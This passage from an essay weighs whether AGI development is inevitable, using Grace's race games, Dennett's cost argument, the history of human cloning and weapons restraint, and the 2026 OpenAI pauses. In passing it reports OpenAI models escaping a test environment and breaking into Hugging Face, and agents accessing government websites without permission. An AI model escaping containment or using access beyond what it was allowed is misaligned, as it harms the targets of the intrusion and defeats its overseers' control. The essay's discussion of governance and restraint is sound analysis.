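A halt would also need verification. Inspectors could find the largest data centres, which use as much electricity as a city, and count the chips inside. They would find it harder to tell whether those chips were training a banned model or running a permitted one for customers, and harder still to detect a few people working on a better algorithm.

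In late July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They want the tools in case a slowdown ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). So the signatories do not think AGI is unstoppable, but they also do not think anyone could yet slow it down reliably.

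### Whether it is really a race

Grace (2022) argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people are too quick to assume an arms race. Grace compares simple games in which two players each decide whether to build. In one, building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has, worth 10 units. In the others, building by either player may also destroy everything both players own. The table gives one player's average result.

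| Who builds | No risk of disaster | 50% risk | Certain disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only you | +9 | −1 | −11 |
| Both | −1 | −6 | −11 |
| Only your rival | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If building AGI carries no risk of disaster, each side should build it regardless of what its rival does, and if disaster is certain, neither should build it. If the chance of disaster is 50%, each side should do the same as its rival.

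We can work out where the advice changes. If the probability of disaster is p, building alone yields

9(1 − p) − 11p = 9 − 20p

which is better than nothing if p is below 45%. If your rival is building anyway, you get −1 − 10p by building and −10 by holding back, so building is better if p is below 90%.

Grace reports that the median AI researcher in surveys gave human extinction from AI a probability of 5% to 10%. With the payoffs used here, that researcher is in an arms race. But the payoffs are invented, as Grace says, and extinction is surely much worse than losing a contest. If disaster means a loss of 1,000 units instead of 10, building alone is a mistake once the probability of disaster, p, is above about 0.9%. The 90% threshold stays the same, because a rival who builds exposes you to the disaster whether you build or not.

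Two players who both fear AGI may still build it if each expects the other to, but both may stop if each can see that the other has stopped. In this situation, telling everyone that AGI is inevitable could help make it happen.

The game assumes that a second builder adds no danger and that nobody can make the other's system safer. Grace also tried a model in which players divide their effort between speed and safety, and half of one player's safety work helps the other. In one example, an unsafe AGI has a 7% chance of causing doom and the rival cares only about speed. The other player's best choice is still to put everything into safety and let the rival win, because the rival's system is then much safer. Grace does not think these models are very good, but they show that competition alone is not enough to make racing rational.

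### Dennett's argument from cost

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought AGI was possible but not likely. In the debate with Chalmers, he compared many imagined AI projects to a bridge across the Atlantic, which people could build but never will because it would be expensive and foolish. In a 2009 interview, he gave the example of a robotic bird that weighs a few ounces, catches flies and lands on twigs. He thought building one would cost far more than sending people to the moon, and that engineers would learn little from it that they could not learn by building the parts separately.

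Dennett (2019) called general AI "possible in principle but not desirable" in *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?*, an essay adapted from the book *Possible Minds*. He wanted "tools, not colleagues", partly because a machine with backups has little to lose. Nobody could effectively punish it for breaking a promise, so its promises would not be credible.

Dennett's comparison with a bridge fails in an important respect, because half a bridge carries no traffic, while companies have been able to sell systems that fall well short of AGI and use the money to build better ones. His argument is also mainly about conscious agents with human-like independence. AGI need not be conscious, and he gives less reason to think nobody would pay for a machine that had the abilities without the consciousness or independence.

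Chalmers replied that people would have strong incentives to let AI act for itself. He pointed out that Tesla's cars had gone from showing drivers a route to following it. Events have mostly supported him. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that by September 2026, OpenAI's agents were independent enough that some had accessed government websites without permission.

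Besides pointing to cost, Dennett wanted governments to license the operators of powerful AI, as they license pharmacists, and to hold people liable if they encouraged too much trust in it. Such laws could make some kinds of AI unprofitable, but only if governments chose to pass them.

### Technologies people have declined to pursue

Grace points out that people don't build most possible technologies, including some valuable ones. Concerns about safety or ethics have slowed technologies including nuclear energy, geoengineering, genetically modified food and human cloning. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year.

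These examples refute the idea that people always build whatever is profitable. But many of them were only delays. The ban on strep A trials ended, and countries still build nuclear power stations. Grace also mentions penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed it in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Economic incentives were weaker than one might expect in that period, but people did then develop the drug.

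#### Human reproductive cloning

Human cloning is a better example of lasting restraint. Scientists in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep in 1996, and a team in Shanghai reported two cloned monkeys in 2018, but nobody has credibly reported a cloned human baby. Many countries with very different cultures ban the practice, although there is no binding worldwide treaty, only a United Nations declaration from 2005.

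People gave up little by not cloning humans. A few infertile or bereaved people might pay for a clone, but most people who want children have other ways to have them. The military value is close to zero, because a clone of a brilliant general would start as a baby and might never become a soldier. Cloning is also inefficient. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, and similar odds in humans would mean many miscarriages and probably some very sick children.

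AGI promises far more profit and military power than editing the genes of human embryos, and much sooner. Breaking the rules could also have much wider effects. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited, and a court later sent him to prison. His breach affected a few children, but a single group that built AGI could copy it onto thousands of computers, so a ban that almost everyone obeyed might still fail.

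Weapons are a closer comparison to AGI because both have military value. Grace counts the limited spread of nuclear weapons as an impressive case of coordination, but that coordination began after several countries had them. Governments agreed in 1972 to give up biological weapons, but the Soviet Union then ran a large secret programme for years. These cases suggest that governments can restrain a technology with military value, but not that they can keep every country from acquiring it.

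### AGI as a research goal

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) make a different case against inevitability in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They argue that researchers should replace the goal of AGI with many specific goals, chosen with help from other disciplines and from the people AI affects.

One of their reasons is that fields can adopt goals through luck and incentives, without good scientific or social grounds. For example, researchers neglected neural networks for decades while industry invested heavily in programs built on hand-written rules. They also cite a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits, a goal that reflects a choice about what matters. An earlier paper by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argues more generally that which technologies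 are worth building is a political and social question.

They need only the claim that AGI can be stopped, and they are right about that. But their proposal might not prevent it. A company that wanted only better programming, translation and medical advice could find that one general model did all three more cheaply than separate models. If it kept improving that model, it might build an AGI without ever aiming to.

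They consider the objection that researchers could keep AGI as a goal and define it better, and admit they cannot rule this out. They answer that people value AGI as a single vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many goals, and that the term attracts hype however carefully anyone defines it. The second point is a good reason to use the term less, but it has little bearing on what companies will build.

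### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI also found signs that Astra, a model it was developing, might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by pausing one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and putting its largest planned run of that kind on hold. The company reported "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that monitoring its models added about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

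Anthropic had said days earlier that it did not need to pause if it followed its own safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that both companies were slowing some releases and preparing to go public, but that "neither is stopping." It also quotes Andrew Freedman of the safety organisation Fathom, who expected market pressure to help determine how long such efforts last.

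Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman discussed a voluntary pause with rival companies in September, but that agreement looked difficult. OpenAI was short of computing power at the time and had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 plan, so it may have given up less than usual by slowing its research.

Later that month OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models, its second pause in three months (KQED, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). It then held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company said "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont).

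OpenAI, a leading company, slowed down twice while its main rival carried on, which counts against the view that competition makes any restraint impossible. But OpenAI presented both pauses as temporary, and the first lasted only two weeks.

#### Governments and investors

A government could slow AI more than a single company can, because it can bind every company in its country. OpenAI and Anthropic were already dealing with a voluntary federal review in August, according to Axios, though the government had not published the details. Banning the training of new models would be a much larger step, and an American ban would not bind a Chinese developer.

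Investors could also slow AI without intending to. If shares in AI companies fell sharply, the companies would find it harder to raise money for data centres. But a crash is unlikely to stop AI development altogether. People kept building the internet even though American technology shares lost more than three-quarters of their value between 2000 and 2002.

#### Delaying and stopping

Nothing in 2026 tested whether people could stop AGI, because nobody with the power to do so tried. Stopping it permanently would be much harder than any of these pauses. Suppose a worldwide ban has a 95% chance of surviving each year. Its chance of lasting fifty years is

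0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08

or 8%. At 99% a year, the chance rises to about 61%. Falling costs would tend to weaken a ban over time, while a strong taboo, like the one against human cloning, might strengthen it.

A delay can still be worthwhile. Grace criticises the habit of treating any temporary halt as if it achieved nothing. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member quoted by Axios, thinks the purpose of slowing down is to give companies enough time to meet reasonable safety standards. A ten-year delay might be enough for that, even if someone built AGI the year after it ended.

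### Why findings about cognition cannot settle it

A finding about cognition could show that AGI is infeasible, and therefore not inevitable. But no such finding could show that AGI is inevitable, because whether anyone builds it also depends on people's choices. If neuroscientists discovered the brain's learning algorithm and it ran on an ordinary laptop, a ban on AGI would be almost impossible to enforce, because inspectors cannot search every laptop. Even then, the discovery would not determine whether the neuroscientists published the algorithm, or what governments did if it stayed secret.

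If AGI turned out to need a trillion-dollar data centre instead, a few governments could either prevent it by refusing permission or compete to build the first one. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that two people who accept the same forecast may decide differently because they have different aims and options and fear different risks.

Physicists faced such a choice in 1939, when Leo Szilard asked colleagues to keep their results on nuclear fission secret so that Germany could not use them. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris understood the physics as well as Szilard did but published anyway. Within about a year, American journals had begun withholding such papers.
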